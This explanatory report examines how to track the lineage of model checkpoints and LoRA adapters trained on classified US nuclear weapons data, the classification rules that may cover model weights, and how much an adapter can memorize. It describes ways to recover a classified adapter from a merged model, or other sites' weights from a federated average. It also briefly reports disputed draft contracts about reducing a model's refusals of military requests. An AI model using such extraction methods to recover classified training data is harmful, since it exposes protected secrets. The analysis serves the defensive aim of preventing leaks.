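# Lineage tracking for model checkpoints and adapters trained on classified weapons data

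## Checkpoints, adapters and training on classified weapons data

Lineage tracking means recording which models, adapters and datasets a machine-learning model came from. Most developers who do it want to reproduce a result or comply with a licence. It matters more when some of the training data are classified, because a model can retain parts of its training text, and someone who can query the model or copy its files may be able to extract them.

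In the United States, some of the most closely guarded weapons data is Restricted Data, the legal term for nuclear weapons information that is classified by law from the moment it exists. Much of it is held by three laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's warheads. The laboratories already run large language models on a classified computer, and NNSA expects to need models trained on classified data as well. The files this training produces look like any other model files, but they have to stay on the classified side (the accredited systems allowed to hold classified data) and off the unclassified side (all other systems).

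The danger considered here is that a well-meaning employee with a security clearance picks up the wrong file by mistake. Theft and deliberate leaking are discussed only where they show the limits of a safeguard against mistakes.

### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

A stored language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables called matrices. The weights determine how the model responds. During training, software feeds text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted that text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. What the model learns from any one document is spread over many weights and mixed with the effects of everything else, so a security officer cannot redact classified passages from a weights file as they could from a report.

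A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, often stored with the optimizer's state (the running averages that let the software resume where it stopped). Developers save checkpoints regularly because long runs crash. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, a set of slides from Sandia, notes that failures become likelier as models grow, and that training software therefore needs to keep a persistent state from which it can restart. One run can thus leave behind a whole series of checkpoints. Any of them saved after the first classified document went in may carry something of that document, including the half-finished ones that nobody intends to use. They are bulky, too. Carlson puts a single copy of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly published model from Meta with 70 billion weights, at about 130 gigabytes. (The slide gives this as the size with 32-bit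 numbers, but it fits 16-bit ones.)

Organisations usually fine-tune an existing base model instead of training a large one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a narrower set of data. If every weight can change, the result is a second model as large as the first.

An adapter is a cheaper way to the same end. The developer freezes the base model and trains a small set of extra weights on top of it. The usual kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which changes a matrix W of the base model into

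W' = W + (a/r)BA

Here W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the developer chooses the scaling constant a. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. Training adjusts only B and A, and W stays fixed. B normally starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first and acquires its effect entirely from its training data.

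If W is a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a common size, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold 2 × 4096 × 16 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The proportion can be smaller for a whole model, since developers often adapt only some of the matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a rank-16 adapter on two matrices of this size per layer has about 8.4 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 17 megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the base model. Many mail systems would accept the adapter as an attachment, whereas moving the base model requires a deliberate transfer.

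A developer can keep a finished adapter as a separate file or combine it with the base model. If the adapter stays separate, the serving software holds one base model in memory and applies the adapter each request specifies, which lets many groups share one expensive machine. To combine them, the developer computes W' once for each adapted matrix, saves the result as a complete model and discards B and A. This is the simplest case of a merge, a new model made by arithmetic on the weights of existing ones, without further training. The merged model has the same size and layout as the base model and runs in the same software.

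### Running a model on classified data, and training on it

News reports about AI on classified networks often blur the difference between a model reading classified data and a model being trained on it. When a model reads a classified report as part of a question, the text stays in working memory for that exchange, and the weights do not change. Copies of the text may remain in logs, caches and document stores, which security offices are familiar with. Training changes the weights, so the model file may carry the data from then on, even if it is moved or renamed. Nearly everything on the public record so far concerns models reading classified data.

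The best-documented case is at Los Alamos. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, with armed security, brought model weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The weights were for Venado, a supercomputer that researchers from all three weapons laboratories share. NNSA (2025) announced on August 28, 2025 that Venado, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models for work that would include studying how plutonium ages. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. Both announcements describe a model in use, and neither announces any training.

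The weights in those briefcases were moved from the unclassified side to the classified side, which is the easy direction because they contained nothing secret when they arrived. Venado was also moved to the classified side. Vox reports that this cut off some unclassified research projects, which is one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. The laboratory will therefore have both classified and unclassified AI work under way, quite possibly with similar tools and the same base models.

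One sentence in the Vox article goes further than the official announcements, stating that information from the more than 1,000 nuclear tests the United States conducted between 1945 and 1992 is "now training data for artificial intelligence". The article names no model and quotes no official on this point. The surrounding passage is about simulating how a weapon behaves, for which a laboratory might well train small specialised networks rather than a chatbot. The sentence is therefore weak evidence about language models. If true, it would still matter for lineage, because a specialised network has weights and checkpoints like any other.

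### Chandler

For training, the nearest public case is Chandler, a prototype language model that the three laboratories built together. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) described it in December 2025. Each laboratory has data that it cannot easily hand to the other two, so the project used federated learning, a method for training one model on data that stay in several places. It works in rounds:

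1. Each laboratory trains its own copy of the model on its own data, using Torchtitan, an open-source training library from Meta.
2. NVFlare, open-source software from Nvidia, collects the updated weights from the three sites. The data do not move.
3. The software averages the three sets of weights into one and sends the result back for the next round.

Executives at all three laboratories signed a memorandum of understanding that covers data management and the protocols for transferring weights. The laboratories evidently thought that moving weights needed permission.

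Carlson's August 2026 slides appear to describe the same project, though they don't name it. The team used Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights as base models, and later added Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. It used two bodies of text. The first is about 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific papers posted on arXiv since January 2024, which let the researchers compare the federated model with one trained in the ordinary way on all the text at once. The second is what Carlson calls "actual data from three labs", of which Sandia's initial share was about 150 million tokens.

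Neither source says that any of that data was classified. Carlson calls it "proprietary" and Sandia Lab News describes the datasets as "not easily shareable", but both descriptions also fit plenty of unclassified material. Si Hammond, who directs NNSA's advanced computing programme, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets, and called federated training a critical tool for this. Chandler is best read as a trial of federated training for that later use.

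The rehearsal shows how quickly model files multiply. The tests on arXiv papers used eight rounds. In each round, three laboratories each sent in a set of weights and one average came back, so a single run produced 32 sets of weights, whether or not anyone saved them all. The averaging is also a merge in the sense given above, so the lineage of the final model includes all three laboratories' data in every round. Producing more models doesn't require a supercomputer. Carlson reports that training the 8-billion-weight model on the whole arXiv set took 45 hours on four Nvidia H100 processors, and 28 hours in the federated version, some of which may have been spent waiting in a queue.

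Carlson says the project aims to "share the model without sharing the data". This can only work to the extent that the weights carry something from the data. The hope is that they carry general knowledge but no verbatim passages. Sandia Lab News lists, among the questions for further research, how to improve the model while making sure it does not memorize or replicate the laboratories' data. Until someone answers that question, a laboratory that trains on secret text has to assume that some of the text may be recoverable.

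### The Pentagon's plan and the NNSA cloud

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026, citing a US defense official, that the Defense Department was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centers, using a copy of the company's model. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see them only in rare cases and with a clearance. Before any training on classified data, the department would test how well the models perform after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery. Earlier contracts covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data, so this would be a first for large language models. Engadget's *The Defense Department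 reportedly plans to train AI models* names OpenAI and xAI as the likely suppliers.

The data include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Neither summary mentions nuclear weapons design, but the plan belongs in this section because the technical problem is the same.

There appears to be no public report, as of early December 2026, that this training has begun, but the department's use of finished models has grown. San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* reported that the department reached agreements in May 2026 with seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. An official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to those of other vendors. Vincent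 calls the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", but that platform is unclassified. A low-rank adapter works only with the base model it was trained from. If the department had already trained adapters for Anthropic's models, it would now have a collection of secret files that have no current use and that people could easily forget to delete.

The Pentagon's published contracts with AI companies do not show whether training on classified data is under way. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. They cover the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with later amendments. The contracts mention "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" and allow the companies to receive benchmark datasets, but neither necessarily involves training on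 classified data. The government redacted the work descriptions it added later, so the public pages do not rule out such training.

On the nuclear side, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment on June 30, 2026, built with Amazon Web Services, for data up to the level of Secret/Restricted Data. It is the first cloud with agency-wide authorization to process such data, and it will host NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national programme of AI for science that a presidential order launched in November 2025. The announcement does not mention training models, but it describes laboratories, plants and sites working with common tools in one environment while "maintaining boundaries" between them. This could make a checkpoint from one site much easier to find and use at another, where people may have the right clearance but no need to know what went into it.

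### Four accidents

Even if a laboratory properly stores a model or adapter it has trained on classified weapons data, four things can go wrong without anyone intending harm.

1. A classified checkpoint becomes the starting point for something else. An engineer looking for a good 8-billion-weight model finds one in a shared directory that handles physics unusually well, trains it further on published papers, and names the result after the new project. The log of that second run lists only public data, and the log is accurate.

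2. Someone merges a classified adapter into a larger model. The adapter's own file, with whatever warning its name contained, drops out of the picture. What remains has the same dimensions as an ordinary copy of the base model, and the base model may be one that anybody can download.

3. The serving software applies an adapter for the wrong users. A name in the request, or a default in a configuration file, selects the adapter, and one wrong entry is enough to give one group answers shaped by another group's data. No file moves in this case, so a check on file transfers would not catch it.

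4. An employee publishes a file. This might be an upload to a public model repository from the wrong folder, or a correct upload that happens to include an intermediate checkpoint. Strangers may have copies within minutes, and no one can call them back.

Reusing or merging weights doesn't expose classified data as long as the resulting model stays where it is, but it separates the weights from the label describing what they contain. Once the label is gone, people are far more likely to serve or publish the model, which exposes the data. In a realistic failure, one person might train an adapter, a second merge it, a third fine-tune the merged model and a fourth release it, all over two years, and only the first would ever have handled a classified document.

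To move from the classified side to the public, a file would also have to pass whatever review the laboratory requires for moving data out. A reviewer cannot check sixteen gigabytes of weights by reading them, as they would a document. They can question the model and check its answers for secrets, but questions they did not ask might still reveal some. In practice, the decision depends on the file's recorded origin, and therefore on whether the records are complete.

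Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon plan is unlikely to leak information to the outside world if the department sets the system up correctly. Mehta sees exposure inside government as the larger risk. Engadget gives the example of a single model used across the whole Defense Department, which could pass information to personnel who lack the clearance for it. This would be the serving accident on a very large scale, and it could happen without an adapter if one model were trained on everything.

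The ranking seems right for the system Mehta had in mind, a military version of a company's model that stays on military networks. It fits the weapons laboratories less well, because they also do open science and Carlson's team there builds on base models that circulate freely on the unclassified side. A mislabelled file there would look like it belonged in a public release. The condition that the system be set up correctly is also broad, because each of the four accidents is a way of getting the set-up wrong.

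No accident with classified weights appears to be on the public record. This is mildly reassuring at best, because there is also hardly any public confirmation of training on classified data, and an agency that had such an accident would have good reason to keep quiet about it. A small comparison is the reported accidental disclosure of ordinary documents by the Defense Department. It released contract papers to The Intercept, and two of them suggested that the department had asked OpenAI to minimize how often its model refuses military requests. The department and the company replied that these two were drafts, that the government had handed them over by mistake, and that the final contract contained no such provision.

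## When model weights count as classified

No public US rule settles whether the weights of a model trained on secret data are themselves classified. Officials wrote the existing rules for documents, hardware and ordinary software, but the definitions are broad enough to cover weights. A laboratory therefore has good reason to handle such a model as classified, even if nobody has extracted secret data from it.

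### Categories of nuclear weapons data

Most American secrets are classified under an executive order. An official decides that information needs protection and sets how long it will last, at most 25 years, under the Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025). Restricted Data instead falls under a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines it by subject and gives it no expiry date.

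The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (DOE Order 452.8A, 2026) sets out the categories that matter for weapons work.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Restricted Data (RD) | Data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on using that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified or moved to another category |
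| Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) | Information moved out of RD because it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons; it is still classified, despite the name |
| Nuclear weapon data (NWD) | All FRD, plus the part of RD that concerns nuclear weapons |
| Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information (CNWDI) | Secret or Top Secret RD that reveals how a nuclear bomb or warhead works or how its components are designed, but not its arming, fuzing and firing systems |
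| Sigma 14 | Ways in which someone could block the authorized use of a US weapon or bring about an unauthorized detonation |
| Sigma 15 | The design and function of the systems that prevent unauthorized use |
| Sigma 20 | Certain designs for improvised nuclear devices, and ways of making them |

The Sigma categories are extra need-to-know restrictions within nuclear weapon data, so a clearance alone does not give access to them. The department's Q clearance covers Secret Restricted Data, while its L clearance goes no higher than Confidential Restricted Data and Secret FRD. Two cleared employees may therefore have different rights to the same model.

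### What the 2026 order requires

The department approved the order on August 5, 2026, and it replaced one from 2011. It applies to federal staff and contractors who create, use, store or send nuclear weapon data "matter". This term means documents or material in any form, including electronic and digital.

Staff must review newly created or modified nuclear weapon data for Sigma content and mark it accordingly. Fine-tuning and merging both seem to count as creating or modifying data, so a run that saves a checkpoint every hour could produce a new item for review every hour. The order also requires staff to keep multiple copies and obsolete matter to a minimum, but most training runs leave both behind.

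Before sending the data, the sender must verify that the recipient has the right access and a need to know, and that the markings are current. The data may exist only on networks whose controls limit access to people with the right clearance, any Sigma authorization that applies, and a need to know "for the specific information being accessed". Sigma data is not allowed on SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information.

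The need-to-know condition is hard to apply to a language model. A document server can record which report a user opened, but a model uses most or all of its weights to answer a question, and nobody can list the training documents that shaped the answer. A cautious laboratory would have to limit the model to people with a need to know for everything in its training set.

Neither the requirements nor the definitions mention AI or model weights. The nearest precedent is Sigma 18, a category that the order abolishes. It covered information that would help a country or group build a credible weapon based on a proven American one, including complete designs and weapon design codes, the programs that simulate how a weapon behaves. Abolishing the category removed one need-to-know restriction but did not declassify the codes, which are still nuclear weapon data wherever their content fits the definition.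 *Classified and Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI)*, from the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, also lists software among the office's classified products.

The department has long held that software can be weapon data. The comparison with weights is imperfect, because people wrote the design codes and a reviewer can read them line by line. But it shows that a file can be classified even if it computes answers instead of stating them.

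Guidance from elsewhere in government deals more with the information entered into AI systems than with the models that training produces. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees how federal agencies handle classified information, issued a notice on AI on March 30, 2026. The notice prohibits staff from entering classified information into a system that is connected to the internet or to any environment not accredited for such information (ISOO 2026). It also distinguishes systems that keep learning from their users from systems that stay fixed after deployment. It gives no method for classifying a model already trained on classified information, and it interprets the executive order, not the Atomic Energy Act.

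Contractors have been less hesitant. Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI* asserts that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification. Roke's *Can we trust machine learned models to keep our secrets* is more careful, advising organisations to give a model the same protection as its training data unless they can be certain the information inside it is safe. Neither document is binding. The department may also have official guidance that outsiders cannot see, because it restricts its detailed classification guides to people who need them.

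### The argument for classifying weights

The case for treating these models as classified can be set out in four steps.

1. Anything that contains Restricted Data is classified.
2. Training can store data in a model's weights.
3. Nobody can show that a given model trained on Restricted Data stored none of it.
4. A laboratory should therefore handle the model as classified.

The first premise is close to the wording of the governing regulation, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations. It defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals classified information", with no exemption for unreadable formats. It defines information as facts, data or knowledge, not the medium that holds them. It also provides for new matter that may contain classified information from a source document "generated in new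 form", a phrase that describes training fairly well.

Feldman (2026) disputes the second premise in *The Collection Fallacy*. The paper argues that the rules for intelligence agencies assume discrete records that someone can tag, search and delete, whereas a fine-tuned model contains no copy of the input documents, only changed weights. It concludes that rules designed for databases cannot be applied coherently to these models, and that agencies that try to follow them will give up on building their own models and buy commercial ones that they cannot inspect.

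Feldman's argument concerns Americans' personal data and is weaker for weapons data. Feldman concedes that models sometimes memorize passages, particularly ones that are frequent or unusual in the training data, and one such passage is enough to reveal a secret. A model that learns only patterns may also be unsafe, because the pattern itself may be secret. Suppose a model learns from many test reports how a weapon's yield depends on some feature of its design. That relationship is Restricted Data even if the model cannot reproduce a sentence from any of the reports.

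Feldman also lists safeguards that make memorization more manageable, including output filters and attempts to provoke leaks before deployment. Filters work better on things with a recognisable form, such as names and account numbers, than on design principles, which can be paraphrased in many ways. An output filter is also separate software, so a copy of the weights doesn't include it.

The third premise is true of most models but has exceptions. A checkpoint saved before the model was trained on any classified documents contains nothing from them, provided the training log is right. The same is true of a low-rank adapter whose B matrix is still all zeros. Differential privacy, another of Feldman's safeguards, comes closest to a general exception. It adds noise during training, which provably limits how much any single example can change the weights. But a fact about a weapon may appear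 in hundreds of reports, each counted as a separate example, and the guarantee weakens with every repetition. Better methods could make the premise false for some models.

The conclusion that a laboratory should protect the weights as if they were classified is weaker than the claim that they are classified, and the Code of Federal Regulations supports it directly. Anyone holding matter that potentially contains Restricted Data must mark it as a working paper and protect it at the highest level and category it might contain until someone with authority has reviewed it. This applies even if nobody has proved that the weights stored any of the data.

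Doubt about a model is usually about whether it contains facts that are already secret, and in that case the regulation requires protection. The regulation also bars the director of the department's Office of Classification from classifying new information when there is "significant doubt" about the need, but that rule applies to doubt about whether a fact should be secret in the first place.

Working-paper status is meant to be temporary. A trained reviewer, called an RD Derivative Classifier, must examine the matter when it leaves the group that created it, when someone files it permanently, or when it is more than 180 days old. Each change restarts the 180 days, so a model in continuous training might not reach the limit, while a checkpoint left unchanged would. The reviewer must base the decision on a classification guide or marked source documents. For a model, the most useful evidence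 will usually be the list of what went into it.

### The "born secret" doctrine

*AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, proposes a narrower test than the four-step argument. The title refers to the doctrine that Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, no matter who produces it or how. The doctrine's best-known test in court was *United States v. The Progressive*. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland, after interviewing scientists and Department of Energy employees, wrote a magazine article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that even if the information was publicly available, presenting certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. The court granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension. The government dropped the case later that year after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court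 ruled on the doctrine.

Zhang and Henderson suggest that openly released weights might be born secret if they hold nuclear information that the public can retrieve. That status might apply to the whole model or only to the weights responsible for the information. If the developer keeps the weights private and can stop the model from disclosing secrets, perhaps only the model's outputs would be classified.

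Labelling only some of the weights is not practical today, because training spreads what a model learns across many of them. The retrieval test is more promising because it ties the label to the harm that classification is meant to prevent. Interim guidance from the Intelligence Community (2024) applies a similar test to commercial models. An agency that acquires one does not generally "collect" its training data, but this depends partly on whether the agency can retrieve the data in its original form, including by reverse engineering, and partly on whether it has the authority and intention to do so.

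The same guidance treats a model differently if an agency has fine-tuned it on its own data. The rules attached to those data still apply, and any limits on searching the data can also apply to querying the model. The guidance does not authorize sharing such a model with another agency, which needs separate consideration. The treatment of an outsider's model therefore depends on whether data can be retrieved from it, while the treatment of an agency's own model depends on where the data came from. A weapons laboratory's fine-tune is the second kind of model, but the guidance is only an analogy because it protects Americans' privacy and does not set classification levels.

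The retrieval test has two faults as a way to prevent accidents. Its result depends on the best extraction method known at the time, and nobody can recall a published file when a better method appears. The test could also make the same file unclassified behind a filter and classified once copied elsewhere, but an employee needs the correct label before copying it.

### High-water marks and classification by content

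There are two broad ways to label a new model. The high-water mark rule gives it the highest classification of any of its inputs. In classification by content, a reviewer labels the model based on what it contains or reveals, regardless of where it came from.

American practice uses some of each. An unclassified paragraph does not become secret by appearing in a secret report, although only authorized people may separate the two. Record-keeping is closer to a high-water mark. OSTI requires the record for each classified product to carry the product's most restrictive category code, which determines who can search for it. Under another part of the Code of Federal Regulations, contractors who write a document from several classified sources must list the sources and apply the longest classification period from any of them.

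"Highest" needs some care with weapons data, because the levels form a ladder but the Sigma categories do not. If input *i* has level ℓᵢ and a set of categories Cᵢ, the output's label should be

level = max(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ), categories = C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

Merging two Secret adapters, one carrying Sigma 15 and the other Sigma 20, produces a Secret model that carries both. Its users need both authorizations, so fewer people may be able to use it than could use either adapter alone.

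The advantage of a high-water mark is that software can apply it from records, without anyone understanding the weights. It tends to err on the side of secrecy, but it can also set a label too low. The Code of Federal Regulations allows officials to classify a large number of unclassified items together when their selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value. A high-water mark would label a model trained on every unclassified report that a weapons laboratory has written as unclassified, even though the model would be a very complete compilation.

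Classifying model weights by their content can correctly mark those that contain classified information and leave the rest unclassified. But it requires a reviewer who can tell what a model contains, and no one can currently do that.

### Labels that never lapse

Under a high-water mark rule, a model can never be classified lower than the models it descends from. Restricted Data is also never declassified automatically. Together, these rules could leave a laboratory with thousands of models permanently marked Secret, most of which contain nothing sensitive.

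*AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) quotes Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, as saying that overclassification "undermines the basic trust that the public has in its government". Overclassifying weights would also do harm inside a laboratory, because staff who see the same warning on every file stop reading it, and researchers who need a model for open work have a motive to get around the label. The regulation forbids classifying information to delay the release of material that needs no protection.

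Individual incentives also encourage overclassification. Anyone whose knowing, wilful or negligent action leads to misclassification may face anything from a reprimand to criminal penalties. These penalties formally apply to both overclassification and underclassification, but an employee who marks a harmless model Secret is unlikely to face any.

Removing a label is deliberately slow. A reviewer who can classify a model as Restricted Data, or raise its level, needs separate authority to declassify it. Only authorized people in the Department of Energy can declassify matter marked as Restricted Data, and they must base the decision on classification guides. For Formerly Restricted Data, authorized people in the Defense Department can do so as well. The Office of Classification, or an official with delegated authority, must also review anything that may contain Restricted Data before its public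 release.

Those officials could declassify the underlying facts, after which it would not matter whether the model had stored them. This is realistic for a narrow training set on an old subject, but hardly for current warhead designs. They could instead determine that the model contains no classified information. Reviewers go through a document line by line when a member of the public asks the department to declassify it, but they have no equivalent method for weights. There appears to be no public case of the department declassifying a trained model either way.

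The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule due to take effect on July 13, 2026, sets the regulation containing the classification procedures to expire five years later unless the Secretary of Energy extends it. Restricted Data would still exist if the regulation expired, because Congress defined it in the Atomic Energy Act.

The overclassification objection is a good reason to record the classification a model inherits from its ancestry separately from the one assigned after any content review. An authorized official could then lower the reviewed classification without erasing the inherited one. But the objection is a poor reason to drop the inherited label by default, because officials can lift an unnecessary restriction later but cannot undo a publication.

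### Five hard cases

Suppose a laboratory trains an adapter on Secret reports, asks it ten thousand questions, and finds no secrets in the answers. Under the high-water mark, the adapter is still Secret. Classification by content may allow a lower level, but the test can't settle this, because it covers only what the adapter revealed in its answers, and the definition also covers what the adapter contains. Outsiders with the file could also examine the weights directly or train the adapter further to extract secrets. The test can prove that the adapter holds secrets, but finding none only makes this less likely. How likely it remains depends partly on how much an adapter of that size can store.

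**A merge with a coefficient of 0.01.** Here an engineer adds one hundredth of a classified adapter's effect to a public base model:

W' = W + 0.01 × (a/r)BA

A model merged with a classified adapter at a coefficient of 0.01 may answer every question exactly as the base model does. It is still classified under the high-water mark rule, which applies however small the adapter's contribution is. Content review should reach the same result, because anyone with the merged model can download the base model, subtract its weights from the merged ones and multiply the difference by 100 to recover the adapter, minus some detail lost to rounding. If the coefficient were exactly zero, the merged weights would be identical to the public ones. The high-water mark rule would still make them Secret, but comparing the two sets of weights would show that this classification is wrong.

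**Saved optimizer state.** Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight being trained. One is of the gradient, the calculated direction and size of the change that would reduce the error, and the other is of the gradient's square. For the adapter described earlier, which has 8.4 million numbers, Adam stores another 16.8 million. At 32 bits each, they take up about 67 megabytes, four times as much as the adapter. At the usual setting, the last ten batches of training text account for about 65% of the gradient average, so the saved file is partly a record of the most recent training text.

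The high-water mark rule treats the optimizer file like any other output of the run. Content review could easily miss it, because reviewers cannot prompt an optimizer state. A laboratory that labels only the adapter leaves the larger optimizer file in the same folder unprotected.

**An average of several laboratories' weights.** If the three weapons laboratories ran federated training like Chandler's on classified data, each set of averaged weights would take the highest classification level of the three laboratories' data and all of its categories. Before each transfer, the sender would have to verify that the recipients had access to all those categories. The project could then require the same clearances as sharing the data, which it was meant to avoid.

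Averaging dilutes each laboratory's contribution, but any one laboratory can partly undo this. If the three sets of weights count equally, it can multiply the average by three and subtract its own weights, which leaves the sum of the other two, exact apart from rounding. With only two participants, the equivalent calculation would recover the other's weights in full. The case for relaxing the rule is stronger if many sites take part and the software adds noise, though someone would still have to show how much protection that gave.

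A model with no classified ancestor, trained entirely on public papers, might still derive how a weapon component has to be built. Zhang and Henderson recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public information, and whose work the government then classified. They expected the risk to grow as models approached the ability of an undergraduate physicist, a level the best models have since passed.

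A model whose inputs are all unclassified has an unclassified high-water mark, but its answer may still be Restricted Data because of its content. The procedure for classifying that answer depends on who runs the model. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until the director of the Office of Classification decides, so a weapons laboratory would have to protect the answer at once. Classification is less automatic than the phrase "born secret" suggests when a private developer generates the information without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make that decision, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice that it has done so.

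The status of the weights is harder to settle. A blog at Canisius University describes a hypothetical setup in which a Top Secret model checks a Secret-level model's answers. It argues that if the checker confirmed that an answer contained Top Secret information, the Secret-level model would become Top Secret and have to go offline. That seems right if the answer was stored in the weights. If the model derived the answer from ordinary physics, using a search engine and a simulator, the secret may exist only in the transcript. Design codes offer some precedent for classifying the weights anyway, since officials classified those programs partly for what they would enable a user to do. But the same reasoning could apply to any sufficiently good physics model.

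A complete and accurate lineage record would show nothing wrong with this model, so a clean record cannot prove that a model contains nothing classified. Someone also has to test what a release candidate can produce, and do so on a classified system, because a successful test creates Restricted Data on the machine that runs it. A weapons scientist who sees such an answer in public cannot warn the developer that it is correct, because the regulation forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature.

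## How much information an adapter can store

Measurements suggest that an adapter of ordinary size can store thousands of pages of text, even though the file is small. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to use only a small part of that capacity, but what it stores can include specific secrets.

### Counting stored bits

Memorization is hard to measure on ordinary text because a model may predict a sentence well either from having stored it or from having learned the language's general patterns. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it only by having stored it. GPT-style models trained from scratch held about 3.6 bits per parameter (a single trainable weight).

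Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied this method to adapters. Each training sequence has 64 tokens, which software picks at random from a list of 2,048. Since 2,048 = 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and the whole sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a compression program can use those probabilities to encode a sequence x in about

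ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x)

bits, where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to the whole sequence. Better predictions give a shorter code. The number of stored bits is the saving compared with 704, or zero if there is no saving:

m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x))

Before adapter training, Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model from Alibaba with half a billion weights, needs about 1,068 bits to encode a random 64-token sequence. This is more than the 704 bits of information in the sequence because the model's predictions are fitted to real language, so the count of stored bits is zero. If some training shortens the code to 800 bits, the adapter has learned the general statistics of random tokens, but the count is still zero because the code is still longer than 704 bits. If the model later gives every correct token a probability of one half, each token takes one bit to encode. The code is then 64 bits long, and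 the adapter has stored 704 − 64 = 640 bits of the sequence.

Tan and colleagues add up the stored bits over all training sequences, repeat this with datasets of different sizes, and take the largest total as the adapter's capacity. In one test, a rank-16 adapter with 197,000 parameters stored 620,000 bits from a dataset containing 1.4 million bits and only 653,000 from one containing 5.8 million, so it was already nearly full with the smaller dataset. The saving on random sequences outside the training set was under a quarter of a bit per sequence, which confirms that the stored bits were specific to the training data.

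### Bits per parameter

The longest runs used a small base model with 2.2 million weights. The table gives the results after 256,000 training steps.

| What the researchers trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model (full fine-tuning) | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
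| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

A rank-16 adapter stores 86% as much information per parameter as a fully fine-tuned model. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while MLP layers process each token's position separately. With about the same number of parameters, the MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter. This may be because an MLP adapter directly changes the model's internal state at a position, whereas an attention adapter works through averages over earlier positions.

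Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. These runs were shorter and the totals were still rising when they ended, so the true capacity is probably higher. The gap between MLP and attention layers was wider on the 0.5-billion-weight model, with 2.27 bits per parameter for MLP layers and 0.53 for attention layers. The researchers did not test models as large as those the weapons laboratories use, so applying these figures to an 8- or 70-billion-weight model is an extrapolation.

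### From bits to pages

A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. Tan and colleagues calculate that at 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, of data that can't be compressed further. The adapter file is about 80 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so the stored data could equal about an eighth of the file's size.

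Text takes up less room than random data, because the base model can already predict much of it and the adapter only has to store the rest. The saving varies with the text, so any estimate in pages depends on an assumed compression rate. If the base model can compress English prose to 1 bit per character, 80 million bits would hold 80 million characters, or about 27,000 pages of 3,000 characters. Tables of measurements are harder to predict, and at 4 bits per character the adapter would hold about 6,700 pages of them.

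The 17-megabyte adapter for Llama 3.1 8B described earlier has 8.4 million parameters, all in attention layers. Even at the 0.53 bits per parameter found for attention layers on the small Qwen model, it could hold roughly 4.5 million bits, or about 1,500 pages of prose.

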